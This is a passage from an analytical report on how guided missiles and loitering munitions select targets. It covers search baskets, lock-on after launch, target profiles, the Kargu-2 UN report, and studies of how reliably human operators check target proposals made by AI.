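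With 2 look-alikes per square kilometre, *m* is 0.57. The truck is alone in the circle 57 per cent of the time, but the seeker picks it 76 per cent of the time because it sometimes picks the truck by chance when look-alikes are also present. With 50 look-alikes per square kilometre, as there might be in a town, *m* is 14 and the chance of picking the truck drops to 7 per cent.

Now suppose the missile gets a new position 5 seconds before the search. The truck can't have gone more than 50 metres, so the circle's area is 1/36 of what it was.

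| Age of the last report | Look-alikes per km² | Expected number in the circle | Chance that the truck is alone | Chance that the seeker picks the truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 | 0.57 | 57% | 76% |
| 30 seconds | 50 | 14 | less than one in a million | 7% |
| 5 seconds | 2 | 0.02 | 98% | 99% |
| 5 seconds | 50 | 0.39 | 68% | 83% |

The circle's area grows with the square of both the target's speed and the age of the report. If a truck moves at 20 metres a second instead of 10, the circle's radius after 30 seconds is 600 metres instead of 300. With only 2 look-alikes per square kilometre, the chance that the seeker picks the truck then drops from 76 to 40 per cent.

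If the truck is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, picking the object nearest the centre is no more likely to select the truck than choosing at random, because any look-alike is just as likely to be the nearest. Picking the nearest object helps only when the truck is more likely to be near the centre than elsewhere, as when it has parked or the missile has predicted its course well.

The calculation leaves out several things, most of which lower the real chance of picking the truck. It assumes the sensor's report was exact. If the report could be 50 metres out, the radius of the circle after a 5-second update grows from 50 to 100 metres, and the chance of picking the truck in the town drops from 83 to 50 per cent. The calculation also assumes the seeker always detects the truck. If the seeker misses it one time in ten, the 76 per cent becomes 69, and when it misses the truck it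 will sometimes lock onto something else.

Vehicles also cluster on roads, at junctions and in parking rows. If the truck is in a convoy of four identical trucks within 50 metres of one another, a random choice among them picks the right one only a quarter of the time, even when the rest of the district is empty and the last report is 5 seconds old. A calculation using the district's average vehicle density would give a much higher chance of hitting the right truck.

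A good seeker, however, reduces the number of look-alikes. If it can tell trucks from cars, the cars no longer count as look-alikes. If it matches the whole scene, as Britton and colleagues proposed, it may pick the right truck out of several. A seeker can also be programmed not to lock on when two objects score about equally. These improvements depend on the software, and a crew can take account of them only if somebody has tested the software in similar surroundings and told the crew the results.

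### Sending a new position during the flight

An update during the flight shrinks the circle, as the example shows. St. John and Hester concluded that without updates, a missile could engage moving targets at very long range only if its seeker had a long range and searched a wide area well. With updates, a cheaper, shorter-range seeker might be enough.

On a flight of several minutes, a moving target could reach a larger area than the seeker could search, so the missile would need at least one update on the target's position. Britton and colleagues point out that if the update comes too early, the target can leave the search area before the missile arrives, and if it comes too late, the missile has already flown past.

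The chance of picking the right target depends on when the sensor saw it, which may be well before the missile received the message, because a radar picture takes time to make and process. If a message arrives 5 seconds before the search but is based on a picture 20 seconds older, the truck has had 25 seconds to move. In the invented town, the chance of picking the truck is then about 10 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a fresh position.

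An update also carries over any mistake in the tracking that produced it. If the aircraft's radar switches to a different truck at a junction, each new message brings the missile closer to the wrong vehicle. Because the basket is small and contains only that truck, the seeker will lock onto it with high confidence. A person watching the original truck may notice the error and stop the updates, but an automatic link will keep sending them.

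St. John and Hester list other drawbacks. A missile that needs updates is no longer fire-and-forget, and the update equipment makes both the missile and the aircraft more expensive. A helicopter operating alone can do less with such a missile, and the shorter-range seeker makes it harder to lock on before launch. It follows that if jamming or a hill cuts the link, the missile must search a large basket with a seeker that its designers chose expecting a small one.

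### What crews did with the radar Hellfire

In March 1995, the US Army staged mock battles in California between Apache companies and a battalion-sized enemy with strong air defences. *Longbow Hellfire*, in DOT&E's annual report for 1998, records that crews of the radar-equipped Apaches often overrode the system's automatic choice of firing mode and selected one that stops the missile from locking on before launch. Firing this way from behind cover greatly improved their chances of surviving, but nobody had fired a live missile like this in any earlier test.

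The crews' preference surprised the testers. It appeared only when the exercise included a realistic threat from air defences, according to DOT&E's *Longbow Apache* in the following year's report. A designer may intend a missile to lock on before launch whenever the target is moving, but a crew under fire can have good reasons to launch it before it locks on.

In October 1995 the Pentagon approved full production of the aircraft and its radar, and required the Army to test the new method, with shots at moving vehicles as the last step. The Army first used computer simulations to cover a wide range of conditions. It then ran the missile's real guidance section in a laboratory, carried the seeker over targets on a slow aircraft, and began eight live firings. The missile entered service in 1998, before those firings were complete.

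In the tests, the chance of finding and hitting the target depended most on its range, its speed and direction relative to the missile, and the delay between locating it and firing. That delay is part of the report's age in the worked example. Direction matters because radar measures movement towards or away from it very precisely, but movement across its view less well, as St. John and Hester also note. By 1999 DOT&E had added another factor, the software's ability to reject background clutter when searching for faster targets at longer ranges.

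The Army suspended the live firings at the fourth shot because the missile's software was producing a high number of unexplained false returns on possible targets. The Army planned to correct the software, repeat that shot and go on to the remaining four. DOT&E praised the simulations but thought that the Army would never have found the fault without live firings. When a missile chooses its object during the search, a false return adds another object it might choose. If the return comes from a rock or a wrecked car, the missile may be wasted on that, but nobody can predict what a fault of this kind will lead it to strike.

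DOT&E published no hit rates for these firings, so they can't supply real values for the worked example. The firings do show that the delay and the clutter measurably affected a production missile.

The Navy later adapted the missile for ships. Defense Daily's *Longbow Missile Test Shows Littoral Attack Capability* reports a trial in which a vessel fired several of them at fast-approaching targets 6 kilometres away. This was probably the first time the missile had locked on after a vertical launch from a ship. The article calls it the first time the missile had locked on after launch at all, but St. John and Hester wrote in 2000 that the Longbow system was already doing so. Open water has fewer objects that could be mistaken for the target than a town does, but a harbour approach may be full of small boats, and anti-ship missiles that search for their own targets have hit vessels that nobody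 had chosen.

A successor, the Joint Air-to-Ground Missile, combines a laser seeker with a radar. It was in production in 2025, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to build JAGM and Hellfire II radar- and laser-guided missiles* (2025). When it relies on its radar and locks on after launch, it must search a basket, as the Longbow Hellfire does.

### A nearly empty sky

Air-to-air missiles search much larger areas, usually with far fewer objects in them. In Rafael's 2003 test, the Python-5 flew about 18.5 kilometres before its seeker switched on.

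To see the effect on the basket, suppose the missile averages 700 metres a second, the target is a jet flying at 250, and the missile receives no updates on the way. These speeds are invented. The missile flies for about 26 seconds without a lock, during which the jet could go 6.6 kilometres in any direction. The circle it could be in covers 137 square kilometres, nearly 500 times the area of the truck's circle. But if there are only ten other aircraft in a square 100 kilometres on a side, the expected number in the circle is 0.14, and picking one aircraft in the circle at random would give the right jet 93 per cent of the time. That is better than the chance of finding the truck among 2 look-alikes per square kilometre.

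As with trucks, the weak point is the assumption that other aircraft are scattered at random. Fighters often fly in pairs, so the nearest aircraft to the target may well be its wingman. A missile that hits the wingman has hit an enemy fighter, but not the one the pilot picked. In a close fight, friendly aircraft are mixed in with the enemy's, and the same mistake could kill a friendly pilot. Published descriptions of the 2003 test mention a single target and no other aircraft nearby. The test showed that the seeker could find a jet at the end of a long flight, but did not test whether the seeker could distinguish the target from other aircraft.

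Locking on after launch also lets a pilot fire at an aircraft behind him. Egozi reports in FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, that Rafael credits lock-on after launch for the Python-5's ability to attack in any direction. The company's brochure, *Python-5*, makes the same claim and adds that pilots can use the missile from very short range to beyond visual range. Before launch, a seeker in the missile's nose cannot see a target behind the aircraft, so the missile must first turn round, using a position from the aircraft's sensors or the pilot's helmet sight, and lock on when the target comes into view.

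Rafael also told Egozi that the seeker could pick up faint targets against clouds and difficult backgrounds. That would reduce the risk of missing the target, but detecting a faint jet is different from telling two similar jets apart. Neither account gives a figure for how often the missile locks onto the aircraft the pilot selected when others are close by.

American engineers had similar plans for the AIM-9X, a modern version of the Sidewinder. Lewis, also writing for FlightGlobal, reported that locking on after launch could extend the missile's range by a third, depending on speed and direction of fire, and allow shots over the shoulder. A pilot firing an early Sidewinder at least heard the seeker's whine first, but a pilot who shoots over his shoulder has to fire before the seeker has found anything. The first aircraft to come into the seeker's view as the missile turns may be his own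 wingman's.

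## Sending a weapon after one object or after a kind of object

HARM and Harpy both home on the radio waves that an air-defence radar sends out, and both can lock on in flight. Pilots usually fire HARM, an American missile, at one radar that a person has already found and chosen. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal is in its memory, so before launch people have chosen only a kind of radar and a place to search.

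A weapon of either sort compares what its sensor detects with a target profile, a description that people stored in it beforehand. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a study by a professor of international law at Exeter, reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets, but find members of a category that people have defined. How much people have chosen therefore depends on how narrow the profile is, and on where and for how long the weapon may search.

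### What a profile contains

The contents of a profile depend on the sensor. For a seeker that detects radar transmissions, it might hold the signal's frequency, the length of each pulse and the gap between pulses. For a radar seeker, it might hold a vehicle's size and the pattern of its radar echoes. For a camera, it could be an outline, or a list of numbers that a neural network produces from pictures of the target.

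*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how American weapons have used such profiles. Work, who was US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, writes that software compares a possible target's characteristics with a library of approved targets, and the weapon does not attack anything outside the library. The size of the search area and the length of the search are separate limits.

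Whether an object is "in the library" is a matter of degree, however. A tank seen through smoke never looks exactly like the stored tank, so the software typically scores how well each object fits and treats any score above a threshold as a match. With a lower threshold, the software overlooks fewer real targets but also matches more objects that aren't targets.

In a made-up example, ten missile launchers are hidden among the ordinary vehicles in an area. With a lower threshold, the profile matches 90 per cent of the launchers and one in 1,000 ordinary vehicles. With a higher threshold, it matches 60 per cent of the launchers and one in 10,000 ordinary vehicles. The same arithmetic applies to any profile.

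| Ordinary vehicles in the area | Threshold | Launchers that match | Ordinary vehicles that match | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Lower | 9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 500 | Higher | 6 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 10,000 | Lower | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 10,000 | Higher | 6 | 1 | 14% |

With the lower threshold, one in twenty of the software's matches is wrong in the smaller area and half are wrong in the larger one, only because the larger area has more traffic. A longer search also raises the share of wrong matches, since more vehicles drive through. If the launchers have left, every match is wrong, whatever the threshold. Real errors are also less evenly spread than these figures imply. If a model of milk tanker resembles a launcher, it may match nearly every time, and the same error will occur in every weapon that carries the same profile.

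Several groups may help set the profile and the threshold, months apart. Engineers decide how the software scores an object and may fix the threshold. Intelligence staff measure the enemy's radars or vehicles and build the library. The crew may only select a type of target and an area shortly before launch, without knowing what score counts as a tank. Work proposes that anyone who authorizes or operates such a weapon should have enough information about its expected performance, the intended target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. For a crew selecting "tank" from a list, that information would have to include how often other objects match the tank profile.

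### HARM: a radar that somebody has found

HARM stands for High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile. Its seeker follows the signal from the enemy's radar and transmits nothing itself. If the crew switch off the radar, the signal disappears.

According to Sari, a HARM fired at a radar that people have already identified does not select its target. The seeker makes the missile more accurate against the target the operator has chosen, and does not compare possible targets. A 2025 US paper, which Sari quotes, is more cautious about lock-on after launch in general. According to that paper, the operator generally fires when he expects the weapon to find and lock onto the target he means to hit.

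His expectation depends on what else is transmitting, since a second radar of the same model a few kilometres away may also match the profile. The missile may also have a direction or a position to work from, which, unlike the profile, connects it to the radar the crew chose.

The same was true of one of the first homing weapons, the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. According to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the Wren ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Nearly every powered ship makes propeller noise, so this profile is about as broad as a torpedo can have. But the submarine crew found an enemy ship before firing at it, and the microphones corrected their aim.

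So a crew can still choose the one object to be struck when the weapon has a very broad profile, provided they release it close enough in space and time that nothing else is likely to match. It is harder to make a profile narrow enough to fit only one vehicle, because it would need something unique to that vehicle. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz thought that weapons might one day recognize an individual tank, ship or aircraft by its own signature, but they described the guided weapons of the time as relying on tight limits on where and for how long the seeker could search.

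### SPICE-250: an assigned target, and perhaps a substitute

The SPICE-250 is a glide bomb from Rafael, the Israeli company that also makes the Python-5. In 2019 Rafael announced software that would let the bomb recognize targets in its camera image, using a neural network trained on the target's characteristics before the mission. According to Rafael, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a target to each bomb. The bombs fly to the area on inertial guidance, and the software then looks for the targets. An operator can stay involved over a data link, or the bomb can finish the attack on its own.

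If each bomb has its own target, a person has chosen the object, and the software uses the profile only to find it again. But the profile describes only a type, so if similar launchers stand nearby, the software also needs their positions or surroundings to tell them apart, as in Britton and colleagues' scene matching.

The assigned launcher may also have left. Rafael let users set their own policy on whether the bomb could then attack a substitute. If an air force forbids substitutes, it has sent the bomb after one launcher, and the bomb should strike nothing if that launcher has left. If the air force allows them, the pilot has expressed a preference for one launcher and accepted any other that the software matches. The bomb, its camera and its training data are identical under either policy, and someone who examined the wreckage might find no sign of which was in force. If the assigned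 launcher had stayed where it was, the two attacks would have looked the same.

### Brimstone: armour inside a box

Brimstone is a British missile derived from the Hellfire. Its first version used a millimetre-wave radar seeker, as the Longbow Hellfire does, and the Royal Air Force wanted it for attacking columns of armoured vehicles. Before launch, the crew could set the missile's search area. The missile ignored whatever it passed on the way, then compared radar echoes inside the area with stored signatures and attacked an object that matched.

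If the crew had watched six tanks halt on a desert road and drew the box tightly around them, they had chosen that group, but if they drew it around a stretch of road where they expected enemy armour, they had chosen only a kind of vehicle.

A "group" of targets can cover a large area. The CBU-105, an American bomb, glides to a group that a person has selected and releases 40 submunitions, which use laser and infrared sensors to find vehicles. According to Work, one bomb is best suited to targets spread over 1,500 by 500 feet, or about seven hectares, and American forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each submunition selects its own vehicle within seconds. If a bus has pulled in behind the column of tanks that the crew saw, the sensors determine whether a submunition strikes it.

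British forces later had Brimstone modified to follow a laser spot as well as its own radar. The usual explanation is that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to mark the target, and a missile searching an area with its radar could not meet that requirement. The timing and design both fit this explanation. The modified missile arrived in the late 2000s, while British aircraft were flying over Afghanistan, and a laser lets a person mark one vehicle and not the one next to it.

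But a force with no rule about marking targets would also have wanted the laser, because the Taliban had few armoured vehicles and a radar profile for tanks is of little use against a pickup or a motorcycle. Both reasons may have applied. Until an official requirement confirms the usual account, it is best treated as a plausible report of one motive. Either way, when Brimstone follows a laser spot, whoever holds the laser chooses the object, as with the laser-guided Hellfire.

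### Harpy: any radar in the library

Harpy's operators launch it into an area chosen beforehand. It flies a search pattern and compares each radar signal it detects with a library of known hostile signals. When a signal matches, Harpy attacks the radar without human confirmation. Sari adds that a weapon of this kind may also have to rank several matching targets in the same area.

Scharre and Horowitz write that the operator of such a weapon does not know which specific target it will attack. In some cases nobody could know. A radar may be switched off in a barn when Harpy takes off. An hour later the radar's crew tow it out and switch it on, and it becomes the target. The radar was not emitting a signal at launch, so a human can only have chosen the kind of object to strike.

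People still decide which radars to put in the library, where Harpy should search and when to launch it. In the full planned process that Sari describes for NATO forces, staff identify a candidate target, develop a file on it, check the intelligence and review whether it is a lawful target. Before the attack, whoever is to carry it out must positively identify the object in front of them as the target the staff approved. When the target is a particular radar, all these steps apply to that radar. With Harpy, people can do the earlier steps only for the category, and a match between a signal and the library replaces both the approval and the identification of the particular radar.

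In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found no other loitering munition in service that selected its own targets. They used the term only for such weapons, which excludes the many newer drones whose operators choose a target over video. The United States had developed several, but none remained in service. Tacit Rainbow, a loitering anti-radar weapon, never entered service, and the Navy withdrew its long-range anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1990s.

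### Moving along the range without changing the weapon

HARM and Harpy could in principle carry the same profile. In normal use, they differ in how much ground and time the profile applies to, and a crew can change that. Sari notes that if a crew widens the release settings of a lock-on-after-launch weapon so that its seeker may take any member of a class within a search area, it begins to resemble weapons like Harpy. Aircrews have, for example, fired HARMs pre-emptively towards a site where a radar might switch on while the missile was in the air. They still had a particular object in mind if they knew of one radar there and expected no other, but not if they fired towards a valley because some radar or other was likely to come on.

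Harpy can also be used in a way that is close to attacking one chosen radar. Suppose its operators load the signature of a single type of radar and confine the search to a few square kilometres around the only radar of that type in the region, which they located that morning. They would then be choosing the target in much the same way as if they had fired a HARM at that radar, although they would still be relying on no second radar of that type arriving while Harpy circled.

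A weapon launched at one object can also end up searching for any object of a similar kind. The anti-ship Tomahawk, which the Navy introduced in the early 1980s but never used in combat, flew towards an enemy ship whose bearing the crew knew and whose range they had estimated. According to Work, if the missile's radar found nothing on arrival, it searched everywhere the ship could have gone at full speed since launch. For a 30-knot ship and a half-hour flight, that is a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. The crew meant to sink one ship, but the missile could have struck any vessel in that circle with a similar enough radar echo. Work therefore groups it with weapons that select their own targets rather than those that go after a target a person has selected.

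The American LOCAAS, a small flying weapon from the years after the 1991 Gulf War, could search a larger area if its crew launched it closer to the target, because it had more fuel left on arrival. According to Work, it could fly 70 miles and then search a box of 62 square miles, about 160 square kilometres. He describes it as a weapon against mobile missile launchers, while Scharre and Horowitz describe it as a weapon against tanks. Both descriptions can be right, since changing the weapon's target library would change the kind of object it searched for.

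LOCAAS worked in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in larger search areas or on longer missions. The invented launchers above show why a weapon that performs well in a small area can worry people in a large one. A data link would have let an operator check each match, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to jam.

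A weapon's hardware limits how it can be used. A HARM flies fast and only briefly, so it cannot circle an area until a radar comes on. Harpy can stay in the air while its operators wait for a target, and they would gain little from that endurance if they only sent it against radars they had already located. A weapon's design is therefore good evidence of how a force expects to use it, but not of what a crew chose on a particular day. Scharre and Horowitz likewise write that a weapon's doctrine and procedures matter as well as its technical specifications. A crew sends a weapon after "this radar" rather than "any such radar" if they have good reason to think that only the object they have chosen will match, and no fixed size of search area marks the difference.

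### A radar's signal and a truck's appearance

Some target profiles are much closer than others to the military reason for attacking an object. Harpy's is fairly close, since it matches the transmissions that make an air-defence radar a threat to aircraft. A crew can hide the radar from Harpy by switching it off, but then the radar can no longer guide missiles.

A signal shows that a certain type of radar is working, but not who owns it, since armies on both sides of a war may have bought the same model or captured it from each other. It also doesn't show whether the radar stands next to a clinic, and a cheap transmitter can imitate it. But Harpy is unlikely to home in on a school bus, because a bus does not emit the pulses of a missile-guidance radar.

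The American CAPTOR mine, which the Navy fielded in 1979, had a similar advantage. It was moored by a cable in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because the mine did not respond to surface ships, no civilian vessels travelled at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. Nobody chose the particular submarine, but in a war the Navy wanted to sink almost anything that matched the mine's target type.

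When a neural network learns a profile of a tank from pictures, it learns whatever features separate the tank pictures from the others. Ideally these are the tracks, turret and gun, but they may also include things that happened to appear with tanks in the training pictures, such as churned mud or a certain camera angle. All of these features are only indirect signs of a threat. A burned-out tank or one in front of a museum may match the profile because it still has its turret, though it threatens no one. A working tank hidden under a net and branches may not match.

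With tanks, the stand-ins are reasonable, since few civilians drive vehicles with turrets. With trucks they are poor. An army truck carrying rockets and a farmer's truck carrying melons may be the same model and colour. The first is a target because of its load and whom it serves, and the picture may show neither. Better training can help software tell trucks from buses, or one make of truck from another, but it cannot recover a difference that the camera did not record. A person watching the same video has the same problem, although he may have seen where the truck was loaded. People are harder still to classify, because a fighter may surrender at any moment, and the software would have to recognize the change.

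Sari observes that forces have so far used automated weapons mainly in places with few civilians, against things that are military by nature, such as missiles and combat aircraft. Sari expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of target and place. That shift would mean relying more on stand-ins. Onboard detection software on small drones is one way the shift could happen.

### What the United Nations said about Kargu-2

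The best-known claim that a weapon of this kind has attacked people comes from a report by the UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya (United Nations, 2021). The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small armed drone with rotors, made by the Turkish company STM. According to the panel, Libya's internationally recognized government announced an offensive on 27 March 2020 against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, and armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel wrote that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data connection, and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

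The passage does not establish that a drone chose and killed people by itself, though many readers took it that way. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted drone carried out any given attack. The passage gives no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 strike. The sentence about programming has no footnote, and it describes what the weapons could do without a connection, not what one did in a particular attack. The month is also uncertain. Sari, like many others, dates the reported use to March 2020, but the panel gives March only as the start of the offensive, and its list of arms transfers gives 27 May as the date the Kargu-2 was identified. The drones may have been in Libya for some time by then.

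"Without data connectivity" also fits several different attacks. An operator could have sent the drone to fixed coordinates, locked it onto a vehicle seen on video so that it could follow the vehicle without the link, or sent it to search an area for anything that matched a profile. Only in the last case would the drone have found an object that nobody had picked out. The word "find" suggests the last case, but the panel did not say what the profile contained or how large the search area was.

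Sari also bases an objection on how armies select targets. Even if the panel's words are accurate, they do not show that the drone itself developed a target, checked the intelligence and approved the attack. People could have done all of that beforehand for a category of target, as Harpy's operators do. This is a good reply to the claim that the Kargu-2 ran the whole process alone, but it does not settle whether a person picked out the vehicles or soldiers that were struck.

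The panel also listed Harpy among the weapons transferred to the government's side. Haftar's forces had the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air-defence vehicle that can aim by radar or by camera. The panel reported heavy Pantsir losses to drones and autonomous weapons, even when the crews used only their optical sensors to avoid jamming. A Pantsir with its radar off gives Harpy no signal to match to its target profile, so an operator watching video or software analysing images must have found those vehicles.

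To identify the retreating supply convoy, a visual profile would have had to distinguish Haftar's trucks from all the others on the same coast road. The panel does not say that the Kargu-2 carried such a profile, and it is hard to see what a camera could have matched other than a gun mounted on the back of a truck or several trucks driving together.

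## Choosing the target on live video during the flight

A weapon launched without a lock can still attack a specific object that a person chose, if that person locks the weapon onto it during flight. The Walleye bomb of 1975 allowed this with a television picture. Anti-tank missiles that send back video, missiles that home on a laser spot, and loitering munitions with a camera in the nose now work the same way.

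### Missiles that send back a picture

The Akeron MP, a French anti-tank missile that entered service in 2018, unrolls an optical fibre behind it as it flies. The fibre carries the seeker's picture to the firing post and the gunner's commands to the missile. Spike LR, an Israeli missile made by Rafael, also uses a fibre, while the longer-ranged Spike NLOS (for "non-line-of-sight") uses a radio link.

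Suppose the truck is behind a ridge, and a soldier on the far side has reported its position. The gunner launches the missile towards that position and watches live video from the missile's camera, which shows the ridge, then the road, then any vehicles on it. He moves a crosshair over the truck and commands the seeker to lock on. A tracker then follows the truck, as in a Javelin, but here the gunner can see what it is following. If the tracker switches to the car behind, he can move the lock back to the truck.

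With the Akeron MP, the operator can also move the lock to a different object during the flight, choose which part of the object to hit, or abort the attack so that the missile comes down without its warhead exploding. He might do this if a civilian stepped in front of the truck.

The Akeron MP also has two modes in which the gunner locks on before launch. In one, he keeps watching and can still redirect or abort the missile. The other is fire-and-forget. Depending on the mode, the gunner either chooses the target only once, before launch, or can change his choice nearly until impact.

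The French Army wanted a missile that could guide itself but that the gunner could also control in flight. In 2010 it bought 260 Javelins instead of more of its older wire-guided missiles because a Javelin needs no guidance after launch, and it asked for the same ability in the missile that became the Akeron MP. But soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had often fired anti-tank missiles at strongpoints in populated areas, and harm to nearby civilians had become a serious political problem. Letting the gunner watch the flight and abort the strike is one way to address this problem.

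### A laser spot placed after launch

A laser-guided missile such as the Hellfire sends no picture back. Its seeker detects reflected laser light pulsing at a preset rate, so it can filter out other lasers. The person aiming the laser uses a separate sight, which may be on the launching aircraft, a drone, or a tripod on the ground.

A missile that locks on after launch first flies towards the target area without a laser spot to follow. An operator then puts the sight's crosshair on the target and switches on the laser, and the seeker finds the spot and locks onto it. The operator can do this well into the flight, provided the missile still has time to find the spot and turn towards it.

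Because the missile follows the laser spot, the operator can change the target by moving the crosshair to another truck within the missile's reach. The aim can also shift by accident, for instance if a branch in front of the truck catches part of the beam. The laser-guided Hellfire has no link for an abort command, so to call off the attack, the operator has to move the spot to empty ground, where the warhead will explode. If he switches the laser off instead, the missile flies on unguided and may land anywhere near its last course. In a crowded town, there may be no empty ground close enough to call off the attack safely.

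His view of the truck doesn't improve as the missile gets closer, because the camera stays on the aircraft. But an aircraft's sight is usually much better than a camera small enough to fit in a missile, and a drone crew may have been watching the truck for hours before anyone fired.

### A drone that circles until its operator decides

A loitering munition gives its operator more time to choose a target. He watches the video from its camera, often with a map beside it, while the aircraft circles. When he sees the truck, he taps it on the screen or puts a crosshair over it, and the tracker keeps it in view. Many models need a separate command to attack, so he can hold a lock for minutes before deciding whether to strike.

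Some models still accept an abort command, usually called a wave-off, during the dive. The aircraft then pulls up and starts circling again. The Spike Firefly, a small Israeli munition with rotors, can even fly back to its operator. Aborting a missile uses it up, whereas a wave-off uses only some battery or fuel. A soldier with one missile left may well be slower to abort than a soldier whose drone can make another pass.

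Pilots of the small attack drones common in Ukraine often don't lock on to a target. They steer by hand using live video until impact, and can turn away as long as the video lasts and they have room to turn.

### What the operator can see, and when

An operator watching video from the weapon sees the truck in more detail as the weapon gets closer. The table below uses a hypothetical camera with 640 pixels across a view 5 degrees wide, on a missile flying at 150 metres a second towards a 7-metre truck seen from the side.

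| Distance to the truck | Width of the scene in view | Length of the truck in the picture | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 m | 350 m | 13 elements | 27 seconds |
| 2,000 m | 175 m | 26 elements | 13 seconds |
| 1,000 m | 87 m | 51 elements | 7 seconds |
| 500 m | 44 m | 103 elements | 3.3 seconds |
| 200 m | 17 m | 257 elements | 1.3 seconds |

At 4 kilometres, this camera shows the truck in no more detail than the Javelin's seeker does at 2. At 500 metres, each element covers about 7 centimetres, and the operator might make out the torn canvas or a red cross on the side. He may therefore have better and more recent evidence for choosing the truck or sparing it than a gunner who locked on before launch. If the truck pulls up beside an ambulance ten seconds into the flight, he can still abort, as the law of war may require.

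But the picture covers a smaller area as the detail improves. At 200 metres it is only 17 metres wide, so it no longer shows somebody standing 12 metres to one side of the truck. Splinters from the Akeron MP's warhead are effective out to 15 metres, so an operator concentrating on the truck in the last seconds may not know that someone has walked close enough to be hit.

Delay also takes away some of the time. Suppose the picture reaches the operator 0.2 seconds late, and he needs a full second to notice a child and react. Suppose too that the missile can accelerate sideways at 30 metres per second squared, and has to land 20 metres away to spare the child. The turn takes

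√(2 × 20 / 30) ≈ 1.2 seconds

Together these take 2.4 seconds, during which the missile flies about 350 metres. Within that distance, the operator sees the truck most clearly but can't steer the missile far enough away to miss it. If he can command the warhead not to explode, the missile doesn't have to turn, and he can decide as late as 180 metres from the truck. A Spike Firefly dives at up to 70 kilometres an hour and takes 26 seconds to cover its last 500 metres, so the same delays matter much less to its operator.

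A delay can also put the crosshair in the wrong place. If the video is a second old, a truck moving at 10 metres a second is 10 metres ahead of its image, and the car behind it may now be where the truck appears on screen. Software can correct for this only if the delay is known and the truck keeps its speed. Radio links often compress the video as well, which removes some fine detail.

### Picking a target and confirming one

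Software can also search the video and draw a box around anything that fits a target profile. The operator then accepts or rejects the box.

An operator who confirms a target that software has marked may look only at that truck, whereas he would look over the whole road if he were picking one himself. If the software has missed the truck he would have picked, he may not notice it. He still approves one particular object, which Harpy's operators never do, but his approval is a choice only if he had enough information and time to refuse. If a weapon were designed to attack unless the operator objected, his silence would be even weaker evidence of a choice, because he might have been looking elsewhere.

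*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), a French study, measured how well aircrew check such proposals while busy flying. Forty military aircrew flew a fighter close to the ground in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a cockpit display showed a target proposed by a simulated drone, a reference object, and a short statement of where one lay relative to the other. Participants had 10 seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half of the statements were wrong.

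On the first flight the aircrew misjudged about half the proposals, no better than guessing. Eighteen of them then spent 45 minutes at a computer judging 160 more, with feedback after each. When they flew again the next day, their error rate fell from 48 to 25 per cent and their average response time from 7.5 to 6.0 seconds. Among the 22 who had no training, the error rate fell from 51 to 43 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

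If the aircrew were as likely to approve a wrong proposal as to refuse a right one, a quarter of the proposals the trained group approved were wrong. On the first flight, about half of the approved proposals were wrong. That was the same share as among all the proposals, so the human check had barely reduced the share of mistakes. The task tested only whether people could check a target's location, and error rates may be quite different for telling an army truck from a farmer's. But requiring a person to press a button clearly doesn't guarantee a useful check.

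How the software marks an object can also sway the operator's judgement of whether it is a target. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, showed 17 volunteers a virtual-reality view from a drone flying over countryside. As each object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI classed it as a target and blue if not. The volunteers knew that the AI made mistakes, and had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer. In poor light they were right about 84 per cent of the time on average, but only 43.5 per cent when the marker was the wrong colour.

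When the researchers combined the volunteers' answers into simulated pairs, the pairs were right 92 per cent of the time with a correct marker and 47 per cent with a wrong one. The light was the same in both cases, so darkness alone can't explain the errors. Simulated teams of eight that decided by majority vote were right at most 43 per cent of the time with a wrong marker, because it had misled most of their members in the same way. Adding a second person to watch the same marked video may therefore give little protection against a wrong marker.

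In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, the cadets got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep their answer or change it. In the easier rounds, wrong advice from the AI led them to change their answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates the rates at about 8 and 18 per cent.

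These rates are much lower than the drone volunteers' error rates, which fits the idea that people are harder to mislead once they have made up their own minds. But the comparison is loose because the cadets also had more time and a clearer picture.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with such advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, nearly all of them, so the 44 per cent seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

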